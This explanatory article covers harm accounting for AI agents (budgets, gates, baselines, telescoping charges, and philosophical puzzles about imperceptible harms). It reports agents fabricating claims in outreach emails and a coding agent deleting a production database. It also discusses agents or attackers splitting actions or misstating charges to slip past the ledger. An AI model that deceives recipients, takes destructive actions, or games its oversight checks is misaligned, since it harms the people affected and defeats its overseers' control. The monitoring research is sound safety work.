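# Adding up harm over an AI agent's actions: sums, thresholds, recovery and irreversible steps

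## Harm accounts for AI agents: the basic idea and three example runs

An AI agent is an AI system with tools, such as a web browser, a file system or an email account, that let it take actions as well as produce text. There is no settled definition, and this one follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic of how people use its models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that agents pursue goals, often ones that a user has stated in ordinary language, with much less human oversight. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, the ability to act is what separates agents from earlier generative models. An agent can cause harm directly, for example by sending money to the wrong account, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does little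 harm until somebody relies on it.

A harm ledger is a running account of the damage an agent does. An operator keeps one to stop the agent before the total gets too high. Most of the difficulty is in counting the harm. Harm may begin only past some level, heal with time, come from a combination of acts that are harmless on their own, or be impossible to undo. A counting rule that handles one of these cases can fail badly on another.

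### The parts of the account

An agent works in steps. At each step it proposes an action, the action runs, and the tool returns a result that the agent can use to choose its next action. The sequence of actions and results in one run is the trajectory. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) represents it as a list of action-observation pairs, and the trajectories in its experiments had between 2 and 25 steps. The prefix is the part of the trajectory that has already happened. While the agent is still working, any judgment about the run can use only the prefix and the next proposed action.

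The ledger records a number, called the charge, for each step. If the harm is financial, the charge can be in dollars. For other kinds of harm, designers tend to use an abstract scale, such as one from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst single harm they are considering. The balance is the current value of the ledger. In the simplest version, the new balance is the old balance plus the charge for the latest step. The budget is the highest balance the agent is allowed to reach.

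A gate enforces the budget. Before each step runs, the gate calculates what the balance would be afterward and allows the step only if that balance is within the budget. The charge is always an estimate because the tool has not yet returned a result.

Designs differ in what the gate does with a step that does not fit the remaining budget. In *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026), the gate stops the agent and hands control to a human or to a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. In *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the gate has six options for any step: run it, verify it first, try it in a sandbox, ask the user what they meant, ask a human for approval, or decline. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), a proposal modelled on insurance reserves, the gate can also substitute a lesser action when the remaining budget does not cover the original one. The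 examples below assume the simplest gate, which stops the run.

### Why checking each step alone is not enough

The alternative is to judge each proposed step separately and keep no account of harm. People already struggle to do this by hand. Anthropic found that humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. One likely explanation it offers is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

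An automatic check can compare numbers accurately and still miss damage that builds up from acceptable steps. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents working for one organisation. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the organisation could tolerate $250,000 of exposure in total. When a price alert gave all the agents the same reason to buy, checks on single orders approved every purchase. The fleet broke the limit in all 300 simulated runs and reached 2.4 times the limit on average. A shared ledger that reserved a charge for each order before it went out kept every run within the limit. Halting all the agents once losses appeared worked poorly because the orders had already gone out. When losses took fifty time steps to observe, exposure reached 2.2 times the limit.

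Harm can also come from a combination of steps. *PASTABench* (2026), a set of 1,139 trajectories for testing safety monitors, is based on the observation that agents seldom do harm in one openly harmful response, and that the risk emerges over several steps. To measure how much a step-by-step check misses, Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent on 40 office and technical tasks in a simulated environment and compared monitors on 72 held-out trajectories, 38 of which contained a violation such as a data leak. A language model that judged each step with no memory of the earlier ones caught 52.6% of the violations (20 of 38) and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe trajectories. Showing it the three most recent actions helped only a little and increased false alarms. Another monitor tracked the most sensitive data the agent had touched so far, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether its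 actions could be undone. It caught 94.7% of the violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe trajectories.

The true gap is probably smaller, because the violation labels came from the same kind of rules that the winning monitor used to classify steps. Those rules also classify steps by the tool's name and the file's sensitivity, so they cannot distinguish an email full of customer records from a properly cleaned summary.

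Yu and colleagues give a reason to expect some gap with any monitor. Suppose two runs end in the same kind of email, but one attaches a note from a private file and the other a note from a public file. If the gate has identical evidence about both emails, it must block both at the same rate. Suppose also that a share *p* of such runs are leaks, and the operator will accept leaks getting through in at most a share *α* of all runs. The gate then has to block at least 1 − *α*/*p* of the harmless emails. If half the runs are leaks and the operator accepts leaks getting through in at most one run in ten, the gate must block at least 80% of the harmless emails.

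The experiment by Yu and colleagues came out slightly worse than this minimum. On 80 constructed leaks and 80 matching harmless runs, with the same tolerance of one in ten, a gate that received only the proposed email stopped every leak but also every harmless email. A gate with the full history stopped every leak and let every harmless email through. Because they built these trajectories to isolate the problem, the result shows how the failure works but not how common it is.

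### How harms combine

H(x) is the harm that step x does alone, and H(x, y) is the harm that steps x and y do together.

- Harm is additive when H(x, y) = H(x) + H(y). An agent that pays two false invoices of $100 each has lost $200.
- Harm is superadditive when the steps together do more than the sum. An agent sends an outsider an encrypted file, and later the password. Either message alone gives away next to nothing, and the pair gives away the file.
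- Harm is subadditive when the steps together do less than the sum. An agent sends the same customer list to the same outsider twice. The second copy adds little.

The ledger is monotone, meaning its balance can rise or stay level over time but never fall. For example, a count of the files an agent has deleted is monotone, whereas a count of the files currently missing can fall if somebody restores a few.

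The ledger in *G-CARB* has a balance that is monotone, meaning it never falls, but is not a sum. The ledger has five categories of harm, among them privacy leaks and irreversible actions. Each category has a flag that changes from 0 to 1 at the first harmful event and stays at 1 even if someone later repairs the damage. The balance is 1 if any flag is on and 0 otherwise. Two unrelated leaks that would each give a balance of 1 alone also give 1 together, not 2, so the balance is subadditive for that pair. When a leak needs two steps, reading a file and sending it, each step alone gives 0 but the two together give 1, so the balance is superadditive for those steps.

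Adding up charges doesn't guarantee a monotone total either. The total can fall if any charge is negative, and a ledger that gives refunds for repaired harm records them as negative charges. Yu and colleagues define a harm ledger as monotone, but the wider sense of the term includes ledgers whose balance can fall.

The choice of rule can affect how an agent behaves as well as how its harm is counted. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training an agent on the sum, the mean or the maximum of the same rewards can lead it to behave differently.

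### Three runs under a plain sum

Three invented runs show how counting rules differ. Each run has a budget of 0.5. Here we use the simplest rule, which adds the charges and stops the run before the balance would exceed the budget.

| Run | What the agent sets out to do | Charges | Total | What the plain sum does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Send ten slightly misleading emails | 0.08 each | 0.80 | Stops the run before the seventh email |
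| B | Take ten steps, one of which deletes a database | 0.80 for the deletion, 0 for the rest | 0.80 | Stops the run before the deletion |
| C | Read a private file, copy a field into a note, email the note outside | 0.05, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.12 | Lets the whole run through, with harm of 0.90 |

In run A, the balance is 0.48 after the agent has sent six misleading emails. A seventh would bring it to 0.56, which is over the budget, so the gate stops the agent before it sends that one. Each email alone is far below the budget, so a check on each one separately would have passed all ten.

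Something close to run A has happened. In the AI Village, a long-running project that gives AI agents their own computers and open-ended goals, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most of the emails contained errors or inventions. One charity had turned down the agents' benefits-screening tool, but over dozens of emails the agents turned this refusal into a claim that the charity had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. In a second batch, which promoted a puzzle game, most of the agents began accurately and became inaccurate after about 5 to 10 emails. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached a person. Counting a flat 0.08 of harm per email fits this episode badly because the later emails were worse than the early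 ones and most of the emails reached nobody they could mislead.

Wherever the deletion falls among the ten steps of Run B, the balance before it is zero and its charge of 0.80 exceeds the budget by itself. A check on single steps with the same limit would also have caught it, so the sum adds nothing. The deletion is blocked only because its charge is so large, and at 0.40 it would have gone through. A run with a single destructive step is realistic. A coding agent deleted the production database of the startup PocketOS in one call, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible, although one of its own models classified them.

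Run C comes from the opening example in *G-CARB*, where an agent reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note out of the organisation. The charges are invented. The balance goes from 0.05 to 0.07 to 0.12, which is less than a quarter of the budget. But the leak causes harm of 0.90, and the 0.78 missing from the balance doesn't belong to any single step.

If each charge depends only on the kind of step, the operator can't choose numbers that stop the leak in run C without also stopping harmless work. To stop run C before its email, the budget would have to be below 0.12, and then run A would end after one email. Much ordinary work would be stopped too. For example, an agent that reads a public file, copies a line and emails it would reach the same 0.12. Raising the charge for outside emails to 0.90 would stop the leak, but it would also stop every other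 outside email. Leaks can also happen without an attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) studies cases where the user's request is innocent, nobody has tampered with the tools, and the agent works out something sensitive by combining results that reveal nothing individually.

### Guarantees and exploits

For any counting rule there are two questions worth asking: what can it guarantee, and how can an agent or an attacker exploit it?

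Mohammadi says his ledger guarantees that the declared charges never add up to more than the budget, provided that the identities behind the actions are genuine, the records stay consistent and the charges come from a trusted source. The actual loss can still exceed the budget if the charges are out of date, if somebody labels an action as a type with a lower charge, or if one event causes many losses that the charges treated as independent. In run C, the declared charges total 0.12, well under the budget of 0.5, but the private data still gets out.

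An outsider who has planted instructions in something the agent reads may try to exploit the gate, and so may the agent itself if the gate keeps it from its goal. One way is to split a harmful act into many small ones. Mohammadi tried this in the purchasing simulation, dividing a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass the limit on single orders. The whole amount passed the checks on single orders, but only $459,000 passed the ledger. Splitting the transfer more finely made no difference, because the pieces carry the same total charge as the whole. Against a plain sum, an attacker does better to look for harms like the one in run C, whose parts all carry small charges.

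## What to charge for a single step

The charges in runs A, B and C were given, but a designer has to work charges out. A charge is always how bad things are after the step minus how bad they are in some other situation, called the baseline. The choice of baseline can give a harmful step a charge of zero.

### Harm compared with what

Researchers who train agents to avoid side effects face the same choice. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines in small simulated worlds.

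One baseline is the state of the world when the run began. Measuring harm against it penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish toward a hungry customer, and an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt so nobody can eat it. With this baseline, a disk that failed on its own would also count against the agent.

Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. This removes the penalty for the disk but gives the agent an incentive to undo good work. In a second test, a vase will break when it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the do-nothing world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent puts the vase back after collecting its reward. According to the review *Low impact agency* (2023), this baseline favours reversing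 past actions whatever harm the reversal does.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer a moving baseline, which compares the result of each action with the world in which the agent did nothing at that step. Each action then counts only once. This misses delayed harm if the comparison covers only the moment right after the action. If an agent schedules a job that will delete files at midnight, no files are missing when it schedules the job, and by midnight the job is part of the baseline. The remedy is to project both worlds forward with the agent idle and compare the two futures. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) adds that undoing an action is sometimes desirable, for example to prevent a delayed side effect, and that the moving baseline discourages all undoing equally. An agent that cancels its own midnight job gets no credit for doing so unless charges can be negative.

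*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing isn't always safe. An agent that has taken a website offline for maintenance does damage if it stops before bringing the site back online.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, therefore let the designer name any default action as the baseline. If U is how well off the affected person is, the harm of an action is the average of

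max(0, U under the default action − U under the actual action)

over what could have happened under the default. The maximum keeps benefits from cancelling harms. Suppose an action gains $100 for half of the people it affects and costs the other half $100. The net effect is zero and the expected harm is $50 per person. Richens and colleagues prove that the change in expected utility always equals expected benefit minus expected harm, so a ledger that records only net effects is leaving out half of the account.

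Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use a default level of well-being, d, in place of a default action. An act does harm only if it caused the outcome, and the amount is

max(0, min(d, U under an alternative) − U under the actual action)

for whichever alternative gives the largest figure. Their example is a $100 restaurant bill where the customary tip is $20 and the customer has only $5. On a scale where $100 is worth 1, leaving $5 does the waiter no harm, because no better alternative was available. Leaving $1 does harm of 0.04.

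The two definitions give different results for a medical case that both papers discuss. Without treatment, half of the patients with a disease die. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 20% of patients die.

For Richens and colleagues, the default is no treatment. Treatment 1 then harms nobody, since everyone who dies would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived untreated. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with all the alternatives and take being cured as the default level. If the two treatments work independently, treatment 2 would have cured 80% of the patients who die under treatment 1, so treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, which is 20% of patients.

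Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and so looks better than one who gives treatment 2. Richens and colleagues answer that the default should depend on the question. If guidelines require treatment 1 and the doctor withholds it, treatment 1 is the default and withholding it is harmful. They also think it odd to call a drug harmful just because another drug would have worked better for some patients.

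For a ledger, the answer from Richens and colleagues seems more usable, but the designer still has to choose the default. If the default is inaction, an agent that monitors a patient and fails to raise the alarm is charged nothing, so where the agent has a duty, the default has to be doing that duty. *Quantifying Harm* requires a similar choice. The earlier *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by the same three researchers, accepts that the verdict depends heavily on the default level. In the worst case, computing harm under their definition also probably takes time exponential in the number of variables. They expect practical models to be small, but Richens and colleagues doubt that, and a gate has to produce a charge before every step.

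The simple comparison with a default can miss harm when several agents work together. Suppose agent 1 leaks a file that agent 2 would otherwise have leaked a moment later. The file would have got out without agent 1's step, so agent 1 is charged nothing. Agent 2 never acted, so it is charged nothing either, and the total includes no harm from a real leak. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by calculating the direct harm, which holds agent 2's behaviour fixed at what it actually was. Since agent 2 didn't leak the file, agent 1 is charged for the leak.

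### Pricing a step like an insurer

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, applies the idea of a default action directly to agents. The runtime is software that sits between the agent and its tools, and it charges each step

risk of taking the step − risk of taking its safe default.

The safe default keeps the intent of the step and commits to as little as possible. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, for paying an invoice it is preparing the payment for approval, and for deleting a database table it is logging the proposed deletion. The contract fixes these pairs in advance because an operator who could pick the default after seeing the charge would pick whichever one made the charge smallest.

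Chen's reference formula measures risk as (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)], where L is the loss, E is the average, and a larger γ gives more weight to bad outcomes. In an invented example, an email has a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss. Its average loss is $100, but with γ = 0.0005 per dollar, the charge is about $1,800. A draft with no chance of causing a loss has a charge of zero.

Since nobody can calculate these risks exactly while the agent waits, the gate deducts a cautious upper estimate. If all the upper estimates hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, then the true charges for the steps that ran also stay within the starting budget with probability at least 1 − δ. The charge depends on the safe default, the risk formula, the models of the environment, the boundaries of the account, and what the designer assumes the agent will do next, and Chen doesn't claim that it is the only correct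 one.

### Charges that depend on earlier steps

The fixed charges in run C fell far short of the harm. Letting a charge depend on what came before closes the gap completely.

Write H₀ for the harm before the run starts, which is zero, and Hₜ for the harm of the prefix after t steps. Charge each step the increase it brings, Hₜ − Hₜ₋₁. For three steps the charges add up to

(H₁ − H₀) + (H₂ − H₁) + (H₃ − H₂) = H₃ − H₀ = H₃.

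Every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel and only the last term remains. This works for any number of steps, and mathematicians call such a sum telescoping.

In run C, let the harm of the prefix be 0.05 after the agent reads the private file, 0.07 after it copies the field, and 0.90 after it emails the note.

| Step | Fixed charge | Harm of the prefix | History-dependent charge |
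|---|---|---|---|
| Read the private file | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Copy a field into a note | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Email the note outside | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Total | 0.12 | | 0.90 |

With a budget of 0.5, the gate now stops the run before the email. If the file had been public, the same email could still count as 0.05 and go through.

The identity holds for any measure of harm, including maximums, thresholds and all-or-nothing flags, so it isn't useful to dispute that harm is a sum of charges. The disagreements are about whether a charge may depend on earlier steps and whether it may be negative. A designer who says a charge may not depend on earlier steps is assuming that harm is additive.

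To use the identity, somebody still has to estimate the harm of every prefix. In run C, all the difficulty is now in recognising that the email carries private data.

It also charges the whole harm of a combination to the step that completes it. With the encrypted file and its password, whichever message the agent sends second gets nearly all of the charge. This suits a gate, because the last step is the only one it can still stop, but it is a poor way to assign blame afterward. Chen mentions an alternative, the Shapley value, which averages each step's contribution over all possible orders and would split the charge equally if neither message does harm alone. But that would put half of the charge on a message the agent had already sent.

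A step's charge is negative whenever the step reduces harm. Say an agent deletes a folder, restores it and deletes it again, so that the harm goes from 0 to 0.3, back to 0 and up to 0.3 again. The charges are 0.3, −0.3 and 0.3, and they add up to the final harm of 0.3. Chen's runtime replaces negative charges with zero, on the principle that it should not subsidise steps that reduce risk, so its total is 0.6. Dropping the negative charges can make the total too high but never too low, and it gives the agent no credit for repairs.

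The identity also connects two of the baselines. Let Lₜ be the loss that follows if the agent takes t steps and then stays idle. Under the moving baseline, with futures compared, the charge for step t is Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁. If negative charges are kept, the charges over a whole run add up to the final loss minus the loss if the agent had never acted, which is the total charge under the do-nothing baseline. The two baselines still give an agent different incentives along the way.

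### What counts as one step

An agent produces a stream of text, reasoning and tool calls, so a designer has to decide where one step ends and the next begins. Chen charges nothing for reasoning or text generation, and charges for an action only if it changes something outside the agent, such as a payment ledger, a database or somebody's inbox, and the agent can't freely and instantly reverse the change by itself.

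In run C this puts the entire charge on the email. *Insuring Every Action*, Chen's experimental companion paper, sorts tool calls into seven classes, and reads carry no charge for side effects. The system records reads in a separate read budget for privacy review, but the paper leaves pricing privacy to future work. Whether the email's charge is large enough to stop run C then depends on whether the estimate accounts for the earlier read.

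However the designer defines a step, splitting an act into several steps should not change its total charge. Otherwise the agent, or whoever runs it, will split acts to lower the charge. Average harm per step fails this requirement because adding steps lowers it.

Suppose the charge for refunding a total of E dollars is E²/10,000. The charge for a single refund of $1,000 is then 100. If five refunds of $200 are each charged as if they were the first, the charge is 4 each, or 20 altogether. Under the telescoping rule, the charges are 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36, which add up to 100. Chen proves that splitting an amount leaves the total charge unchanged whenever each charge is the increase in a function of the running total.

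The proof requires that the risk depend on earlier steps only through the running total and outside facts that splitting can't reset. If the order or combination of steps matters in some other way, Chen accepts that an adversary can arrange the steps to lower the total charge. In run C, a running total that counts only files read and emails sent would not meet this condition. The total would also have to record that the agent now holds private data.

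An operator can also split refunds across accounts. If five refunds go through five accounts that each start at zero, the total charge is 20 again. Chen (2026) proves in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* that pooling the accounts restores the charge of 100 however the operator routes the refunds. The theorem assumes that accounts belonging to the same operator can be identified despite any relabelling or proxy agents, which is likely to be the hard part in practice.

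A failed step needs a rule too. In Chen's tests, the language model Kimi-K2.5 produced malformed tool calls at a rate of about 36%. Those calls never reached the gate, so a ledger that counted only the calls that did would make the agent look very safe. If failures carry no charge, an operator gains from an unreliable model whenever the average charge it avoids is more than the value of a successful call plus the cost of a failure. Charging at least the average amount for each failure removes this incentive. *Insuring Every Action* describes another solution, which is to find up to five valid actions that the malformed call most resembles and apply the highest of their charges.

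### One scale or several accounts

An agent can lose money, expose personal records and break the law in a single run. To add these harms into one total, the designer needs to decide how much each kind counts relative to the others.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that there is no defensible rate for converting between an exposed customer record, a dollar and a compliance breach. Fixing a rate anyway, in their view, hides a value judgment inside a constant. Both are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, writing in a personal capacity, and they start from bank capital. A bank can hold one reserve against many risks because its losses are all in money, so a dollar of reserve covers a dollar of loss wherever it occurs.

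The protections aren't interchangeable either. Hours of human review can't replace the ability to roll back a database. Nagaraj and Lee therefore represent harm as a list of separate quantities, and risk as the set of all combinations of safeguards that would make the deployment acceptable. This lets an organisation declare some limits non-negotiable, which it couldn't do with a single total.

The practical case for one scale is that a gate must either allow or block a step, and it can do this by comparing one number with one budget. A common unit also makes different jobs comparable. *Insuring Every Action* uses the same reserve unit for databases, refunds, online retail and airline bookings, and calculates how much budget each would need to run every step that carries a charge. On average, retail would need 400 units, refunds 520, airlines 1,032 and databases 9,602.

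Those figures also show the danger of pooling different kinds of harm under one budget, because a limit barely tight enough for one kind can be far too loose for another. Deleting one database table takes a reserve of about 6,400 units. When Chen replayed 360 recorded database runs, no run carried out a destructive action at a budget of 6,250. At 6,500, 53% did, and average losses were about as high as with no gate. An agent that handled both databases and refunds under one budget of 6,500 could use it all on refunds, which is twelve times the average refund demand.

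Separate accounts have the opposite weakness, since they can miss harm that is spread across categories. With a budget of 0.5 each for money, privacy and legal breaches, a run can reach 0.45 in all three and pass, although a single balance would have stopped it long before the total reached 1.35.

Chen's design is already a compromise, since it uses one unit but keeps separate accounts by legal entity, time period, type of action and currency. It seems sensible to start with a similar compromise that sets a limit for each kind of harm the organisation refuses to trade off against others, and an overall cap for runs that come close to several limits at once. The cap still needs exchange rates between kinds of harm, but an error in those rates can no longer let one kind of harm use up the whole budget.

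Even if all harms are measured in the same unit, it may matter who bears them. Beckers and colleagues note that a policy that harms 1,000 people by one unit each looks much worse if they all belong to one identifiable group than if they were chosen at random. They suggest adding a penalty when a group's average harm exceeds the population's by more than a set margin. An agent's ledger could include the same penalty if it recorded whom each step harmed and by how much.

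## Whether harms too small to notice should be counted

A charge compares two situations, but sometimes nobody can tell them apart. Suppose all ten emails in run A go to one donor, and each describes a charity's results a little more favourably than the last. No single email changes her opinion enough for her to notice, but after all ten she gives money to a charity she would otherwise have turned down. If a step with no noticeable effect is harmless, every email has a charge of zero, so the balance never changes and the gate allows the whole run.

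This reasoning has the form of the sorites, an ancient puzzle about heaps. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems that no amount of sand is a heap. For harm, the puzzle is whether a series of steps can do serious harm when no single step does any.

### Beans, switches and a dial

In Jonathan Glover's 1975 example, retold in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), a hundred bandits raid a village at lunchtime and each eats one villager's lunch. A week later they have qualms about doing it again, until they notice that each lunch is 100 beans and that nobody can detect a difference of one bean. So each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. The villagers lose their whole lunch again, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any villager.

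In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, who each start the day in mild pain. In the Bad Old Days, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. The victim can't feel any single turn, but a thousand turns leave him in severe pain. In the later case, which Parfit calls the Harmless Torturers, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

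The case closest to run A is Warren Quinn's, because one agent takes every step. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial goes from 0 (off) to 1000. Once a week he may advance the dial by one setting for $10,000, and he may never turn it back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he seems to have a good reason to advance. By setting 1000 he has $10 million and, as White (2017) describes it, is in so much pain that he would give all the money back to have the device turned off.

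Parfit traces the puzzle to two assumptions:

- (A) Pain cannot get better or worse by an amount the person could not notice.
- (B) If one pain is at least as bad as a second, and the second is at least as bad as a third, then the first is at least as bad as the third.

(A) implies that a victim's pain after one turn of the switch is no worse than before it, and that his pain after two turns is no worse than after one. (B) then implies that his pain after two turns is no worse than at the start. Repeating this reasoning for a thousand turns gives the absurd result that severe pain is no worse than mild pain, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

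Anyone who keeps a ledger accepts (B), because a balance is a number and numbers are always in a consistent order. If the harm rises from 0 to 0.80 over the ten emails, the increases can't all be zero, and at least one must be 0.08 or more. This doesn't settle how the 0.80 divides among the emails, or whether harm of this kind has an exact size at all.

### A small charge for every step

Lecture notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) explain Glover's answer, the Principle of Divisibility. When many acts together cause a definite harm, each act counts as a fraction of that harm rather than as zero. A bandit who takes one bean from each of a hundred plates has taken a hundred beans, which is one lunch, the same amount he took the week before. In run A, each email's share is a tenth of 0.80, or 0.08, which is the charge the ledger was already using.

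Parfit rejects (A), and so counts a harm too small to notice as a small positive amount. He thinks a pain is worse if the person minds it more or has a stronger desire for it to stop, and that this can change slightly without the person noticing. People make small mistakes when they report their experiences, and he sees no reason why pain should be an exception.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, doubts that a pain can get worse without feeling any worse, because what is bad about pain is how it feels. But he accepts that other parts of well-being might change imperceptibly, and most harms in an agent's ledger are of this other kind. A donor who loses $3 through a rounding error is $3 poorer whether or not she notices, and someone can hold a false belief without feeling anything. The strongest reason for refusing to count unnoticeable harms therefore hardly applies to money, privacy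 or deception.

Equal shares have a different weakness: they count actions that make no difference. In Kagan's example, five people save 25 lives when four rescuers would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, someone who could have saved another person elsewhere would be justified in joining as the fifth rescuer, despite adding nothing. Similarly, if the donor in run A has made up her mind after the eighth email, the last two do no harm, but equal shares still charge 0.08 for each. The first eight should then be charged 0.10 each on average, and if each were charged exactly 0.10, the gate would stop the run before the sixth email instead of the seventh. A gate also can't calculate equal shares while the agent is still running, because the total number of emails isn't known yet. Charging each step the increase it brings, as in the telescoping rule, avoids both problems.

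Parfit changed his mind about whether to judge single acts or groups. In *Reasons and Persons* he imagines that only one torturer comes to work, and that the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. The torturer presses his button once and makes no noticeable difference to their pain. Parfit was inclined to think this was wrong, but he knew many people who disagreed. He therefore recommended the less controversial explanation that the Harmless Torturers act wrongly because of what they do together.

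In a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, he withdrew this and argued that the effects of single acts are enough. Suppose the machines have already been half primed, either by other torturers or by a flash of lightning. Pressing the button does the same thing to the victims in both cases, so he thought the moral objection to pressing it must be the same too. If a human fundraiser has already sent the donor five exaggerated emails, on this view the agent's first email does the same harm as a sixth email would. This view is more useful to the designer of a gate, because a gate has to assign a charge to one step by one agent.

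According to the draft, assigning the same amount of harm to each act is correct only if each act has the same effect however many others there are. For example, every altruist who pours a pint into a water cart gives each of the thirsty men one more drop, but once the cart is full, another pint has no effect. Between these extremes, each extra act may do a little less than the one before.

Parfit makes a similar point about small chances. Suppose each component of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe, and engineers ignore all chances that small. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million component-days is about 63%. Similarly, rounding each small harm down to zero when adding up an agent's harm can hide a large total.

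### An expected charge

Kagan prefers to say that most steps do no harm and a few do a lot. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order that causes 25 chickens to suffer. On average, that is one chicken's suffering per purchase. In general, if one of *n* acts will trigger a harm of size *B* and nobody knows which, the expected harm of each act is *B*/*n*.

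Suppose one of the ten emails in run A will tip the donor into giving. Each email then has a 1 in 10 chance of doing harm of 0.80, so its expected harm is 0.08. This is the same as Glover's figure, but it changes if the gate can check after each email whether the donor has decided to give. As long as the donor hasn't, the email that tips them must be among those left, so the expected harm rises to about 0.09 for the second email, 0.40 for the ninth and 0.80 for the tenth.

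Information can also reduce the charge to zero. Kagan accepts that a customer who knew that exactly 66 other chickens would sell that day would do no harm by buying the 67th, since the butcher orders two crates either way. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that appealing to expected consequences fails to solve the problem. According to Richard Yetter Chappell's blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Julia Nefsky takes up Budolfson's point that supply chains have buffers. Somebody who knows about the buffers may be confident that the trigger is far away, in which case the expected harm of a purchase is well below the average. In a ledger, an agent could abuse this to lower its own charges if the gate accepts, without checking, its claims about how far the donor is from deciding.

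None of this helps if there is no trigger, as seems to be the case with the torture machine. Kagan argues that such a case is impossible. Suppose the machine has a thousand switches and the victim is asked "Are you in pain?" at every possible setting. He says no with no switches on and yes with all thousand on. If neighbouring settings always felt the same, his answer would never change. So at least one setting must feel different from its neighbour, though the difference may be as small as reporting mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10.

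Nefsky replied in 2011 that this does not follow where the outcome is vague. "Pain" has no sharp boundary. Someone naming the colours in a long row of patches running from red to orange has to stop saying "red" somewhere, but the patch where she stops may look just like the one before it. Similarly, the victim's answer can change without any change in what he feels. If no single switch makes a difference, Kagan has no trigger whose probability he can multiply by the harm. *What Is the Point of Helping?* accepts her reasons and calls Kagan's approach untenable.

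Chappell (2013), in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, defends Kagan's side. He argues that at least some contributions make a difference in these cases. Either many each make a very small difference, or a few trigger large ones, and the expected harm is much the same. The word "pain" may be vague, but how bad the pain is can still be a matter of degree. Quinn's figures support this. If the self-torturer would give back $10 million to escape the pain of a thousand steps, and the value of the money and the badness of the pain can be added up on one scale, then at least one step must add pain that outweighs the $10,000 paid for it.

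Kagan says his argument doesn't solve the sorites about heaps. That puzzle needs only the claim that one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, which can be true even if a grain makes a visible difference. So Nefsky's objection is strongest against a ledger that records harm as yes or no, because there may be no email at which the entry "the donor has been misled" should change from 0 to 1. If the ledger instead records how far the donor's estimate of the charity is from the truth, every email can change the entry a little, and nobody needs to decide when she became misled.

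### Differences that one comparison misses

In *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argue against Quinn's premise that neighbouring settings feel the same, and apply the result to moral puzzles about groups. Tenenbaum and Raffman set out the argument before criticising it in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012). During a trial period, the self-torturer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one in words such as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". Afterwards he checks how often he used each description at each setting. Since the first and last settings get very different descriptions, the frequencies must change somewhere in between. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. That is evidence that the second setting hurts more on average,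 so he should assign it a higher expected pain, even if a single comparison would never show the difference.

This turns an unnoticeable harm into something a designer could measure, but measuring it one step at a time takes many trials. To tell 3.7% from 4% with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the self-torturer would need about 65,000 trials at each setting. If ten steps raise the figure from 3.7% to 6.7%, about 860 trials at each end are enough. For run A, a designer would need far fewer readers to compare a group shown no emails with a group shown all ten than to test each email separately. Dividing the difference in how many would give by ten yields the average harm per email, but doesn't show whether later emails do more harm than early ones.

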